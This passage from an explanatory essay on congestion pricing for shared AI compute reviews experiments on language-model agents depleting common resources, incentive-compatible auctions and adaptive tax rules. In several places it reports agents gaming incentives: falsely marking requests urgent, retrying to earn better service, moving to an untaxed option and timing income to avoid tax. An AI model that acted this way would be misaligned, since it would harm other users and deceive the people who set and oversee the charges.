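*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to a fixed token budget for several tasks. Each task should get tokens until the gain from the next token falls to a shadow price common to all the tasks. To set that price for a shared pool, the regulator has to know how many credits remain and forecast how many jobs will arrive before the reset and what they will be worth.

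### Why a constant tax is usually wrong

Whether the resource is a queue, a limit or a pool, one more request does almost no harm most of the time, but the harm rises steeply when capacity runs short. Suppose the efficient load on the server in the first table is 50 requests a second for twenty hours of the day and 95 for the other four. At one point per second of delay, the right tax is 0.02 points in the quiet hours and 3.8 in the busy ones. A constant tax at the day's average of 0.65 points would be more than thirty times too high in the quiet hours and about a sixth of the right level in the busy ones.

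Actual prices vary much less than the cost of a request does. According to Sanabria, DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, charges twice as much at peak times as at other times. In his model of a provider based on Google, one more casual query during the nightly surge costs the system $145, about ten thousand times as much as in a quiet hour. The dollar figure means little because nearly all of it comes from a backlog penalty whose size he chose. Sanabria and colleagues also point out that two requests with the same number of tokens can cause different delays, depending on how bursty the traffic is and whether the server still has part of the text in its cache.

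Research on roads suggests that a simple toll can still work fairly well. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) compared constant tolls with continuously varying ones in models of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and New York City. Under the constant toll that raises the most revenue, total costs to travellers were at most 8 to 25% above the minimum in realistic cases. For the tolls actually in force, the gap was under 1%. But the models cover only commuting, so they don't test whether the same toll would also suit an empty road at night. The results also depend on public transport being a reasonable alternative, and an agent tied to one provider may have no alternative. For compute with regular busy hours, charging one rate during those hours and a lower one the rest of the time might capture much of the benefit, though it would do little about a sudden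 surge. When damage rises steeply with use, that also affects whether a tax or a quota works better.

### What the delayed work is worth

In the queue calculations, every agent lost the same number of points per second of delay. In practice, a regulator can measure the load but not these losses. At 90 requests a second, one more request adds a total of 0.9 seconds of delay for the other agents. If those agents are coding assistants with people waiting, and each loses one point per second, the damage is 0.9 points. If they are writing overnight summaries and each loses 0.02 points per second, the damage is 0.018 points, so the right tax is one-fiftieth as large at the same load.

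*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) includes these differences in a congestion price for each model. The price covers the extra cost of delay for all types of job that use the model. Once the prices are known, the cheapest route for each type of job can be found independently. But somebody first has to supply the cost of delay for each type.

The regulator could ask the agents how much delay harms them, but they may have reason to answer falsely. If the answers determine who goes first, every agent gains by calling its work urgent. If they determine a tax with no refund, agents may gain by understating the harm, because all four agents in the running example are better off with a lower rate. A learning agent can come to answer falsely without intending to deceive anyone, just by finding that requests marked urgent come back sooner.

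An auction can remove this incentive. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which users bid for earlier service and each pays for the loss its bid causes the others. Suppose going first is worth 5 points to one agent and 3 to another. The first agent wins and pays 3, the amount the other loses by going second. Lowering its bid wouldn't reduce this payment unless the bid fell below 3, and then it would lose first place. If the second agent bid 6 to get ahead, it would pay 5 points for something worth 3 to it. Each agent therefore does best by bidding its true value. The payment is a Pigouvian charge, and the bids supply the information that the regulator lacks.

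In tests where the values of different requests were unrelated, the auction raised welfare by 12 to 18.6% compared with an order that ignored bids. The auction kept requests that begin with the same text together so the server could reuse earlier work. Serving requests strictly by bid, which puts the most urgent work first, increased average delay by up to twelve times.

However, truthful bidding is best only within a single round. An agent that always bids truthfully could use up its daily budget by noon, so it has to scale its bids down, in effect putting a shadow price on its budget. Agents with tighter budgets then bid less for equally urgent work, and the order of service may no longer reflect what the work is worth.

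Providers can also infer urgency from customers' choices. *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derived priority prices that maximise the net value of a simple queue and give users no reason to misstate how urgent their work is. McDougall and Sankaralingam show that offering a fast, expensive tier and a slow, cheap one can separate users in a similar way. Their separation condition held in 83% of the 105 configurations they tested. But their seller sets prices to maximise profit, and two tiers give only a rough idea of what a delay costs.

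Sanabria suggests using the provider's own records, such as how often users repeat a question or abandon a task after a poor answer. This avoids asking anyone, but agents can influence these records too. If agents that retry more get better service, a learning agent may learn to retry more.

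## How language-model agents use a shared resource

A Pigouvian tax helps only if agents over-use a resource when it is free and cut back when they have to pay. Delaney's participants did both. Researchers have often tested whether language models over-use a free resource, but they have much less evidence on how the models respond to a charge.

### Over-use when the resource is free

The best-known test is GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. A group of agents shares a fishery, a pasture or a river, and the same rules apply to all three. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes these rules. The resource holds up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 100. If fewer than 5 units remain, the resource collapses. Five agents could take 10 units each in every round, because the 50 they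 leave would grow back to 100. The agents are told to harvest as much as possible over the long run, and they can negotiate between rounds. Most groups in the original study still failed to preserve the resource. *AgentCity* (2026) reports that GovSim's best survival rate was below 54%.

Newer models do better when fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the fishery with groups of five agents, using eight later models and five runs for each. Each agent needed seven fish a round to stay in the game, so the group needed 35, well under the 50 that a full lake could replace. The fishery lasted all twelve rounds with at least one agent left in 72.5% of runs, and the rest failed even though there were enough fish for everyone. In a harder version, the lake shrank until it could replace only 32.5 fish a round, and 20%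 of runs lasted. The total supply in that version was just enough for all five agents, so a careful group could have survived.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, measured over-use against what a planner could achieve. Each of four agents manages an electricity supply that has a surplus by day and runs short at night. All four can draw on a shared reserve, which renews itself fastest when half full. Each agent is instructed to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. The agents know that the reserve is finite and that heavy use can shrink its capacity for everyone. They can't communicate or see what the others take, and they don't know that the run will last 24 rounds.

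The four agents together need 11 kWh a round from the reserve if none cuts its consumption. The main experiment varied only how fast the reserve renews, with ten runs per condition for each of three models. The table shows the reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below half full as a fraction of the half-full level. The last two columns show what purely self-interested agents would do if they valued the next round's supply at 95% or 90% of the current round's.

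| Fastest renewal (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested, 95% | Self-interested, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.582 |

A planner acting for all four agents would keep the gap at zero in every row. The models did almost as well while the reserve could keep up with their needs, but all three drew it down once it couldn't. In the last row, the agents emptied the reserve almost completely in 29 of the 30 runs. They then had to draw on the public grid, with over 93% of that emergency supply coming in the second half of the run. They could have avoided most of this by giving up roughly 5% of their night-time demand from the start.

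The same agents, with the same instructions, left the reserve alone when it was plentiful, so a tax would have had nothing to correct. The results come from one set of instructions and from groups of copies of a single model. Two of the three models were small, cheap versions. Mixed groups or stronger models might behave differently.

### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share a rate-limited API. The assistants don't know one another and can't negotiate, and if too many of them use the API heavily, everyone's requests slow down. As a case of real damage, the paper cites crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and sent so much traffic that some sites went down, as if under deliberate attack. A crawler can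 be an ordinary program that doesn't decide how heavily to use a shared resource, so this case is better evidence about free access than about language models.

The experiment used a resource that regrows. In each of 20 rounds, an agent takes either its full share of the stock or half that share. If every agent takes half its share, the stock never declines, but a single round in which every agent takes its full share destroys the stock permanently. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) each wrote hundreds of strategies and turned them into short programs, which played in groups of 4 to 256. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group.

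Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, even when all of them were selfish. In groups of 64, they reached only half of the possible welfare, even when all of them were meant to serve the group. The other two models' strategies that were meant to serve the group kept welfare high at every group size.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. With groups of four, the population settled at 91% of the attainable welfare, and 44% of users were selfish. With groups of 64, it settled at 15%, and 81% were selfish. This fits the earlier arithmetic for the credit pool, where an agent bears less of the loss it causes as the group grows. Willis and colleagues also suggest that a small group will sometimes consist entirely of restrained agents, which almost never happens in a group of 64, and that these agents then do so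 well that others copy them.

In this simulation, users switched to selfish instructions because these gave them better results, while the models themselves did not become more selfish. A tax on heavy use would reduce the advantage of selfish instructions. Reid and colleagues say that agents may start to take more when they see others taking too much.

### Whether more capable agents do better

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, concluded that whether more capable agents manage a shared resource better depends on how scarce the resource is. In the study, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve only some of them at once and overloads if too many try. The agents run on models with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. Each model receives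 a string of digits showing recent demand and predicts the next digit, without reading instructions or reasoning about the game. A separate program then turns that prediction into a probability of using the resource.

Johnson compared agents at five levels of sophistication. At the lowest level, agents use no model, and each tosses a coin weighted so that average demand equals capacity. Higher levels add different models, a simple form of learning and the ability to form groups. If the resource can serve only one agent, the coin-tossing agents overload it in 26% of rounds and the most elaborate agents in 91.5%. The ranking reverses once there is room for more than about half of the agents, and the elaborate agents then cause almost no overload.

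This happens because the most elaborate agents usually split into two blocs of three, whose members tend to act together, plus one agent on its own. A bloc of three overloads a resource with room for two but fits in one with room for four. The experiment does not fully support the claim in Johnson's title. The coin is set using the resource's capacity, which the agents are never told, and adding learning to a tiny model is very different from replacing it with a better one.

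*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compares larger, more capable models with smaller ones in 43 runs of three or four agents. The agents know the resource's capacity. Each scores a point for using the resource when it isn't overloaded or staying away when it is, and otherwise loses a point. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would overload it in 31.25%.

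Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the prompts gave the agents. This seriously weakens the comparison because personality had a larger effect than model size. When three larger models shared a resource with room for one, overload was 25% if the prompt described every agent as cautious and 89% if it described them all as optimistic. All the models tested are also well behind current models.

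Other experiments kept the model the same and let it reason for longer. At the lowest renewal rate in the energy experiment, more reasoning reduced Gemini's reserve gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. Rehm's agents also did better with extended reasoning. In the harshest version of the fishery, the share of runs that lasted to the end without any agent starving rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. But in all eleven successful runs, the agents had passed laws that expelled some of their own members. More reasoning can help agents live within a limit, but they may do so in ways their owners would not want.

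### Three causes of over-use

An agent may overuse a shared resource because the harm falls on others, because it doesn't foresee that the resource will run out, or because it can't predict what the other agents will do. The experiments rarely separate these causes, even though a tax affects each one differently.

Pigou's tax directly addresses overuse caused by self-interest. The agent already understands the harm, so only what it pays has to change.

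A failure to foresee depletion can hurt the agent itself. In the energy experiment, self-interested agents that valued the next round at 95% of the present one would have preserved the reserve, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the results. The models behaved more like agents that valued the next round at 90 to 92%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim that the models actually discount the future this way, since poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews itself or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. Their benchmark covers only strategies in which an agent always requests, contributes and saves the same fractions.

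A tax can correct short-sighted use if the regulator charges agents now for the later loss. The rate has to be higher than usual because a short-sighted agent also ignores the share of the loss that falls on itself. In the example with ten agents, the tax of 0.9 points a credit left out that share, which was a tenth of the loss, so the rate should rise to the full point. With four equal agents, it would rise from 0.75 points to 1. The regulator also has to charge the agent when it uses the credit, since the agent would overlook a bill that came at the end of the month.

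Better information might help these agents too, although its effect on Delaney's participants soon faded.

Coordination is harder to fix with a price. In Mori and Johnson's game with four agents and room for two, the best outcome is for two agents to use the resource while the other two wait, but nothing in the game determines which two. If all four choose at random and each cares only about its own score, in equilibrium each uses the resource 65% of the time. The resource then overloads in 57% of rounds, close to the rate for the smaller models. Self-interest, rather than poor reasoning, could therefore explain much of the gap between those models and the coin.

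The Pigouvian tax in this game is 0.75 points per use. It would lower each agent's use to half of all rounds and overload to 31%, the same as with the coin. The group's combined score would improve from about −1.8 points a round to −1.5, compared with 0 if the agents took turns. The tax corrects average demand but doesn't coordinate which agents use the resource in each round. To do that, the agents need a schedule, a queue or some way to reach an agreement.

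The agents in Rehm's fishery could talk to each other but still exhausted it in most runs of the harder version. When they could also pass binding laws, the share of runs that lasted to the end without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75% in the easy version, though the study made so many comparisons that the difference could be chance. In the harder version, the share stayed at 5%.

Telling a model how its partner will behave removes one possible cause of over-use, which is wrong predictions about the partner. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by having a model share a resource with a scripted partner and disclosing the partner's rule in the prompt. Any remaining over-use must come from the model's preferences or from mistakes in its planning. An organisation could run a similar test on its own agents before deciding whether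 a price is the right remedy.

### How agents respond to charges and penalties

Most of the evidence on penalties comes from public goods games, in which agents help the group by putting tokens into a common pot rather than by limiting what they take from a shared resource.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game in which seven agents play 15 rounds and each receive 20 tokens per round. The game multiplies all contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each agent does best by contributing nothing. At the start of each round, agents also choose between a group without sanctions and one where members can spend a token to take three from another member or give another member one.

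Llama 3.3 70B, a model without special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average and joined the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and joined that group 28% of the time. In one explanation it wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Another reasoning model, o3-mini at medium effort, however, always joined the group with sanctions, although it contributed only 11.1 tokens. The evidence is limited, with five runs for most models and one each for two of the reasoning models, and all of these models are now old.

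For a regulator, the models' choice of group matters more than their contributions, because o1-mini mostly chose the group in which nobody could penalise it. An agent might similarly move to an untaxed API if it can. The study provides less evidence about how agents behave once they face a penalty, because every model that used sanctions gave more rewards than punishments.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, assigned four agents to a group for ten rounds. In some games, agents could spend a token to take three from another agent after seeing what everyone had contributed. In experiments with people, this option raises final-round contributions by about 12 of the 20 tokens. With six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

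That result may not apply to a tax, because several of the models punished the wrong agents. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, so contributing less was a sensible response. A tax avoids this problem because the regulator sets it by a fixed rule. Teo also tried calling the same penalty a "fee", a "deduction" or "points", and none of these names had a consistent effect.

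Teo also found that the models hardly adjusted their play from round to round, whereas people's contributions fell steadily as they saw what others did. This finding is more worrying for a regulator. Teo describes the models as static "level-k" players, a term from a theory that ranks players by how many steps ahead they think about one another. Teo argues that a model uses the same level throughout a given type of game. The largest model did respond to figures in its prompt, contributing about half a token more when told that the others would contribute one token more. If this carries over to prices, a rate stated in the agent's instructions may work better than one it has to learn from its bills. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, though, and Teo notes at least one difference in stronger models, which do stop cooperating in the last round.

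Simulated road tolls come closer to an actual charge. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, used one language model to represent all the travellers on a small network. Each day the model was given the travel times and tolls and named the roads to use more, and a fixed rule then moved some of the traffic to those roads. In one setting, 69% of travellers paid 30 Hong Kong dollars to save 13 minutes, about what they would earn in that time on their stated salary. When the basic travel time on the free road was five minutes shorter, only 55% paid.

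The model weighed money against time reasonably, but its choices were also affected by an option that shouldn't have mattered. Sun and Li added a third road that was both slower and more expensive than the toll road. Hardly any agents took it, but the toll road's share rose from 55% to 66% because it looked better by comparison. A provider that offers several tiers of service might shift demand in the same way without changing any price. However, the prompt asked for human-like reasoning, and Sun and Li never varied the toll on a given road, so the experiment doesn't show how much use falls when the price rises.

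A limited search of research papers found no experiment that charges language-model agents a fixed tax per unit of a shared resource and measures how much less they use. The closest study, *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), includes a Pigouvian tax in a model of farmers who share water. But a mathematical solver calculates how much the farmers irrigate once the tax is part of their payoffs, so the study assumes the response that an experiment would need to measure.

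*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes a game that could easily be used to test a Pigouvian tax on language-model agents. Four players each take up to 30 tokens from a common resource. The Nash equilibrium is about 18.4 tokens each, and the group does best at about 11.5. Given the payoffs, the Pigouvian tax would be about 0.86 points per token. If the agents respond as the theory assumes, this tax should reduce what each takes from 18.4 tokens to 11.5. Repeating the game at lower and higher tax rates would show how strongly they respond to the tax.

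## How a regulator can find the right tax

Even if agents cut their use when it costs more, the regulator still has to choose the rate. In the four-agent example, it can measure the damage of 30 points a unit before the tax starts, but it cannot measure the right tax, which is 21 points. It therefore has to start with a rough rate and correct it based on how the agents respond, while they are still adjusting to the last rate.

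The regulator can correct the tax with a fixed rule that moves the rate towards the currently measured damage, or it can train a program to set the rate by trial and error.

### Moving the rate towards the measured damage

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, propose a rule that averages the old rate with the latest measurement:

new rate = (1 − β) × old rate + β × damage at current use

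The weight β lies between 0 and 1. "Damage" means the marginal external damage, which the regulator calculates separately for each agent, so agents that use different amounts can face different rates. This makes the tax a tracking tax that moves only part of the way toward the current damage at each update.

Suppose the weight is one half and the four agents settle into their new equilibrium before each update. At a rate of t, each agent uses (70 − t)/7 units. If an agent uses one more unit, it does one point of damage for every unit the other three use.

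| Updates so far | Rate | Use per agent | Damage measured | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 800 |
| 1 | 15 | 7.86 | 23.6 | 965 |
| 2 | 19.3 | 7.24 | 21.7 | 979 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 7.07 | 21.2 | 980 |
| 4 | 20.9 | 7.02 | 21.1 | 980 |

Each update removes five sevenths of the remaining error. The first recovers 165 of the 180 points of welfare lost to overuse, because small errors in the rate reduce welfare only slightly in this example. If the regulator instead adopted each new measurement outright, the rate would go to 30, then 17.1, 22.7 and 20.3, overshooting in both directions before settling at 21. A weight of 0.7 would reach 21 in one update, but the regulator could pick that weight only if it already knew how strongly the agents respond.

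The calculation does not use the 70 points that a unit is worth or the x² term. The regulator needs to know only how much each agent uses and how much one more unit slows the others. Maheshwari and colleagues make a similar point about electricity: if a customer's private costs depend only on its own consumption, the charge depends only on the cost that all customers share. A provider could likewise apply the rule to a queue without knowing what its customers' requests are worth, but it would still need to know what a second of delay costs them.

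### Why the rule can only stop at the optimum

The tax rate stops changing only when it equals the measured damage, and the agents stop adjusting only when each has the level of use that suits it best at that rate. If both have stopped, each agent's gain from one more unit equals the harm that unit does to the others. This is the planner's condition for efficient use, and it holds at the agents' actual level of use. The regulator doesn't have to calculate the optimum, because the tax rate and the agents' use can settle only where this condition holds.

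This argument holds only if welfare has a single peak. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore assume that the social cost is strictly convex, so welfare, as a function of everyone's use, forms a single smooth hill with no flat stretches. The planner's condition then holds only at the top. They also assume that the agents have exactly one Nash equilibrium at every tax rate and that it shifts smoothly as the rate changes. The four-agent example meets both assumptions.

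Showing that the system reaches the resting point requires further conditions. The agents must be able to learn their equilibrium when the tax rate is fixed. The tax rate must move towards its resting point when the agents respond to it fully, and it must change more slowly than the agents do. In the theorem, the weights on the agents' and the regulator's adjustments both shrink towards zero, but the regulator's shrink faster. For instance, after a thousand steps, the agents might move 1.6% of the way to their target at each step, while the tax rate moves 0.2% of the way to its target.

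Without this difference in speed, the regulator can overshoot the right tax. Suppose each of the four agents moves only a tenth of the way towards its best level of use between updates. With a weight of one half, the rate goes to 15, 22.5, 25.7 and 26.5 before drifting back towards 21, because the regulator keeps raising the tax on agents that have not finished responding to the last increase.

A slow tax also makes price-taking more reasonable. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, notes that agents can treat a slowly changing charge as roughly fixed while they learn. However, an agent that noticed its own influence on the rate might do better by using it. The paper also gives conditions under which the rule converges in Cournot competition, where each firm's output lowers the price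 that all firms receive. The four-agent payoffs have this form, since total use of X lowers the value of every unit from 70 to 70 − X.

The theorem doesn't cover a constant weight of one half. That weight works for the four agents because the damage changes gradually as they cut back. On the crowded server with a right tax of 0.9 points a request, raising the tax by 0.01 points near that level lowers the measured damage by 0.19. Any constant weight above a tenth would then make the tax overshoot by more each time, so it would never settle.

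Shrinking weights avoid this, but they suit a resource whose demand stays the same. If traffic doubles after a thousand updates, a regulator whose weight has shrunk to 0.2% will take hundreds more updates to catch up. For an API with daily peaks, a small constant weight is probably more useful, even though the guarantee no longer applies. The regulator could also keep a separate rate for each hour of the day and update each one only from that hour's traffic.

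The theorem also does not guarantee that a regulator will find the right tax from every starting point. For road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence only for tolls that start near the right ones.

### Why not simply follow welfare uphill?

A more obvious method is to change the tax slightly, see whether welfare rises, and keep moving the tax in whichever direction improves welfare. Many earlier studies of adaptive taxes use a version of this method, based on the slope of welfare with respect to the tax. To calculate that slope, the regulator has to know or estimate how the agents' equilibrium would respond to a change in the rate, whereas the averaging rule requires only the damage at current use.

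Following the slope can also leave the regulator stuck at a bad tax. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two identical roads, where the travel time on each is proportional to its share of the traffic. The best split is half and half. Suppose the toll is 0 on the first road and 2 on the second, so everyone takes the first. Changing either toll slightly would not change any driver's route, so the slope of welfare is zero. A regulator following the slope would stop there, and drivers would spend twice as long on the road as they would with the best split.

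The averaging rule escapes this trap because it moves each toll toward the damage one more driver would do, which is 1 on the crowded road and 0 on the empty one. With a weight of one half, the toll becomes 0.5 on the crowded road and 1 on the empty one, and a quarter of the traffic switches. The next update brings both tolls to 0.625, and the traffic divides evenly. Two servers with badly wrong prices would behave the same way.

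### A tax that can rest at a bad equilibrium

Welfare may have more than one peak when users differ in how much they mind delay. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025), an unfinished draft on road tolls, shows how a tax that follows current use can then go wrong.

In the example, half of the drivers lose three times as much from each minute of delay as the other half, and they choose between two identical roads. The arithmetic is the same for two identical servers shared by urgent agents, which have people waiting, and patient agents, which are writing overnight summaries. The best arrangement keeps one server fast by giving it only five twelfths of the total traffic, all of it urgent. The other server carries all the patient work and the remaining sixth of the urgent work. This lowers the total loss from delay by about 4% compared with splitting both groups evenly.

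Now suppose both groups split evenly between the two servers. The servers are equally slow, and one more request does the same damage on either, so the tax is the same on both and no agent gains by switching. Even though the regulator has measured the damage perfectly, the cost of delay is the same as it would be with no tax.

The system is unlikely to stay at the even split for ever, because the split is a saddle point. The system returns to it after a push in one direction but moves away after a push in another. Fujishima models learning by "replicator dynamics", in which a choice gains users when it does better than average and loses them when it does worse. Under these dynamics, a slight tendency for urgent agents to prefer one server grows until the groups have separated. Near the even split, however, this tendency grows at only about an eighteenth of the speed at which the system returns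 after a push in the stable direction. Agents could therefore waste capacity for a long time before they separate.

Fujishima's remedy is to set each toll as if the best mix of users were already in place. The regulator calculates the average cost of delay among the users who would be on each road at the optimum, then multiplies it by the traffic it currently observes there. With two servers, if the cost of delay is 1.5 for urgent agents and 0.5 for patient ones, the regulator multiplies traffic by 1.5 on the server meant for urgent work and by 0.64 on the other. At the even split, the tolls are 0.75 and 0.32, so agents start to move to the cheaper server. As it fills up, the urgent agents have more reason to pay for the fast one.

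The regulator only has to count the traffic on each server and doesn't need to know which requests are urgent. Fujishima proves that the system then reaches the chosen optimum for two groups and two separate roads, but the draft has no proof for larger networks. The remedy also requires the regulator to know the optimum in advance, and the averaging rule was attractive because it avoided this. A provider that knew enough to use Fujishima's toll could get much of the same effect by offering a fast, expensive tier and a slow, cheap one.

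### Training a program to set the tax

Both of these methods need a formula for the damage, which may be impossible to write down if an agent's use does harm much later or through a long chain of other agents' reactions. A program can instead learn the tax by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher numerical reward. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2025) do this for a Pigouvian tax in *LOPT* ("Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax"), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

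LOPT adds a tax-setting program, the planner, to a game that other programs, the agents, are learning to play. At each step, the planner receives the state of the whole game, every agent's action and reward, and the amount of tax it has saved. It then sets a tax rate for each agent, which is the share of that agent's reward it takes. It also chooses how to divide the revenue among the agents as allowances and how much of its savings to release. The planner's own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, with a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance. Each agent learns from its reward minus its tax plus its allowance.

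LOPT taxes an agent's reward rather than its resource use. The planner can still discourage harmful actions because it can set a different rate after each action. In the first of the two test games, however, every rate lies between 0 and 100%, so the planner can take at most the whole reward for an action. When the damage is larger than that, the planner has to make up the difference by rewarding agents that behave better.

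That game, Escape Room, has two or three agents. An agent that goes through the door earns 10 points, but the door opens only if one other agent (two in the larger version) pulls a lever. Each agent that pulls the lever loses a point and gets nothing in return. The best possible total is 9 points with two agents and 8 with three. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed completely. LOPT reached the best total in both versions, with all agents doing their part in the first step. Its planner taxed the agent that escaped and rewarded those at the lever. In LIO, an earlier method, the agents themselves learn to reward one another. They came close to the best total but sometimes failed to cooperate.

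The second game, Cleanup, resembles a shared resource more closely. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the water supply, and cleaning it up earns nothing. With two agents, LOPT came close to the best total on both a small and a larger map. Several other methods also did well on the small map, so LOPT's advantage appears mainly on the larger one. With five agents on a much bigger map, LOPT outperformed the three methods that Hua and colleagues compared it with. The margin is hard to determine because they show the scores only as learning curves.

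In a sample run, five agents divided up the work. Two picked apples full time and paid heavy taxes, one only cleaned and got its reward from allowances, and the other two did some of each. No one had programmed these roles. A flat tax on apples with no allowance would have given the cleaner no reason to clean.

### The theory behind LOPT

The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Hua and colleagues' first theorem is that there are always tax and allowance rates that charge an agent for its externality. Their second is that a planner that maximises welfare will arrive at charges "qualitatively equivalent" to the right ones. Both theorems ignore the agents' influence on one another, and the proofs consider one agent at a time and assume that all the others are already doing what is best for the group. Like the textbook derivation, the theorems therefore don't explain how agents that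 are still learning would all reach the optimum.

"Qualitatively equivalent" is also a weak standard, because the proof requires only that the agent prefer the best action to any other after the charge. When an agent chooses between picking apples and cleaning, a tax on picking set at twice the damage it causes could meet that standard, just as the right tax would. A planner can therefore steer agents well without having measured the damage, although Hua and colleagues say that LOPT quantifies it.

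The formula in the main text also appears to have the wrong sign. It defines an agent's externality as the welfare the group loses when that agent departs from its best action. A tax has to subtract this loss from the agent's reward, but the formula adds it. The appendix subtracts the same quantity, so the plus sign is probably a mistake. But changing the sign is not quite enough, because the group's loss includes the agent's own share, which the agent already takes into account.

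The table applies each version to one of the four agents in the running example, when the other three use 7 units each.

| What the agent maximises | Units it uses |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 12.25 |
| Its payoff plus the group's loss (as printed) | As many as it can |
| Its payoff minus the group's loss | 9.6 |
| Its payoff minus the loss to the other three | 7 |

With the plus sign, the agent's own payoff cancels out, and it gains 21 points from every extra unit because the others lose 21. With the minus sign, its own payoff counts twice, so the charge is too weak. Only the last version is Pigou's tax. The choice of formula doesn't affect the experiments, because the planner learned its rates by trial and error from the agents' total reward instead of calculating them.

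### Learned prices in a fish market

Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues trained a price-setter for a resource that can run out permanently (*AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, the extended version of their 2023 paper). Eight fishing agents share four stocks of fish and sell their catch to buyers whose budgets and tastes change every round. The agents see only the last prices and their own effort and earnings, while the price-setter sees the stocks, everyone's effort and what the buyers would pay. A government could implement the price-setter's prices by taxing or subsidising the difference between them and the market prices.

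The baseline prices clear the market in every round, so buyers take the whole catch, and are set without regard to the fish left for later. The price-setter's reward gave equal weight to the sellers' earnings, the buyers' satisfaction, fairness and the state of the stocks. With these weights, sellers and buyers were each about 7% worse off than at market prices, but the most depleted stock was 28.5% below its natural level instead of 34%.

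The difference was larger when fish were scarce. Market prices led to the permanent loss of a stock in 9.8% of runs, compared with 4.6% under the learned prices. When the price-setter's only goal was the state of the stocks, the figure fell to 2.2%. In the version with more plentiful fish, pursuing that goal alone cut the sellers' earnings by 31%.

The most encouraging result for a regulator of compute is that the price-setter still worked when it knew buyers' valuations only to the nearest of ten bands. Buyers were 11.5% worse off than at market prices, compared with 7% when the price-setter had better information, while the stocks did somewhat better. A compute provider might similarly need only a rough idea of which jobs are urgent.

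But the learned prices were on average 170 to 437% higher than the market's, depending on the fish. Danassis and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from the market price, which reduced the gap to 17–20%. With these smaller price changes, the stock measure was 33.6% below its natural level, almost the same as under market prices, so most of the benefit for the fish was lost. Danassis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the penalty did not significantly affect the other goals, and they suggest that small "nudges" to market prices may be a realistic way to adopt the method.

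These prices are also not strictly Pigouvian, because the designers chose how much weight to give a healthy stock relative to a seller's income. A different weight would have produced different prices. A Pigouvian tax would derive the weight from the value of the future catch.

### An earlier tax-setter, and agents that gamed it

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) made the idea of training the tax-setter and the taxpayers together well known. In its simulation, workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. A planner sets income tax rates for seven brackets and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The tax was designed to balance equality and output, so it was not a tax on harm. The planner's rates scored 16% higher on equality multiplied by output than rates from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

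Training the planner and the workers at the same time was unstable. An untrained planner sets roughly random rates, and a very high rate can teach a worker that useful work doesn't pay. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without a tax first, then introduced the tax with a rate cap that rose gradually from 10% to 100%. Like the slow updates in the averaging rule, this gives the agents time to learn how to respond before the tax changes much.

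Some workers learned to avoid tax through ordinary trial and error, although nobody had designed them to look for loopholes. The most skilled worker alternated between periods of high and low income, and so paid less tax than if it had earned the same total evenly. The learned tax still did well overall.

### From trained agents to deployed ones

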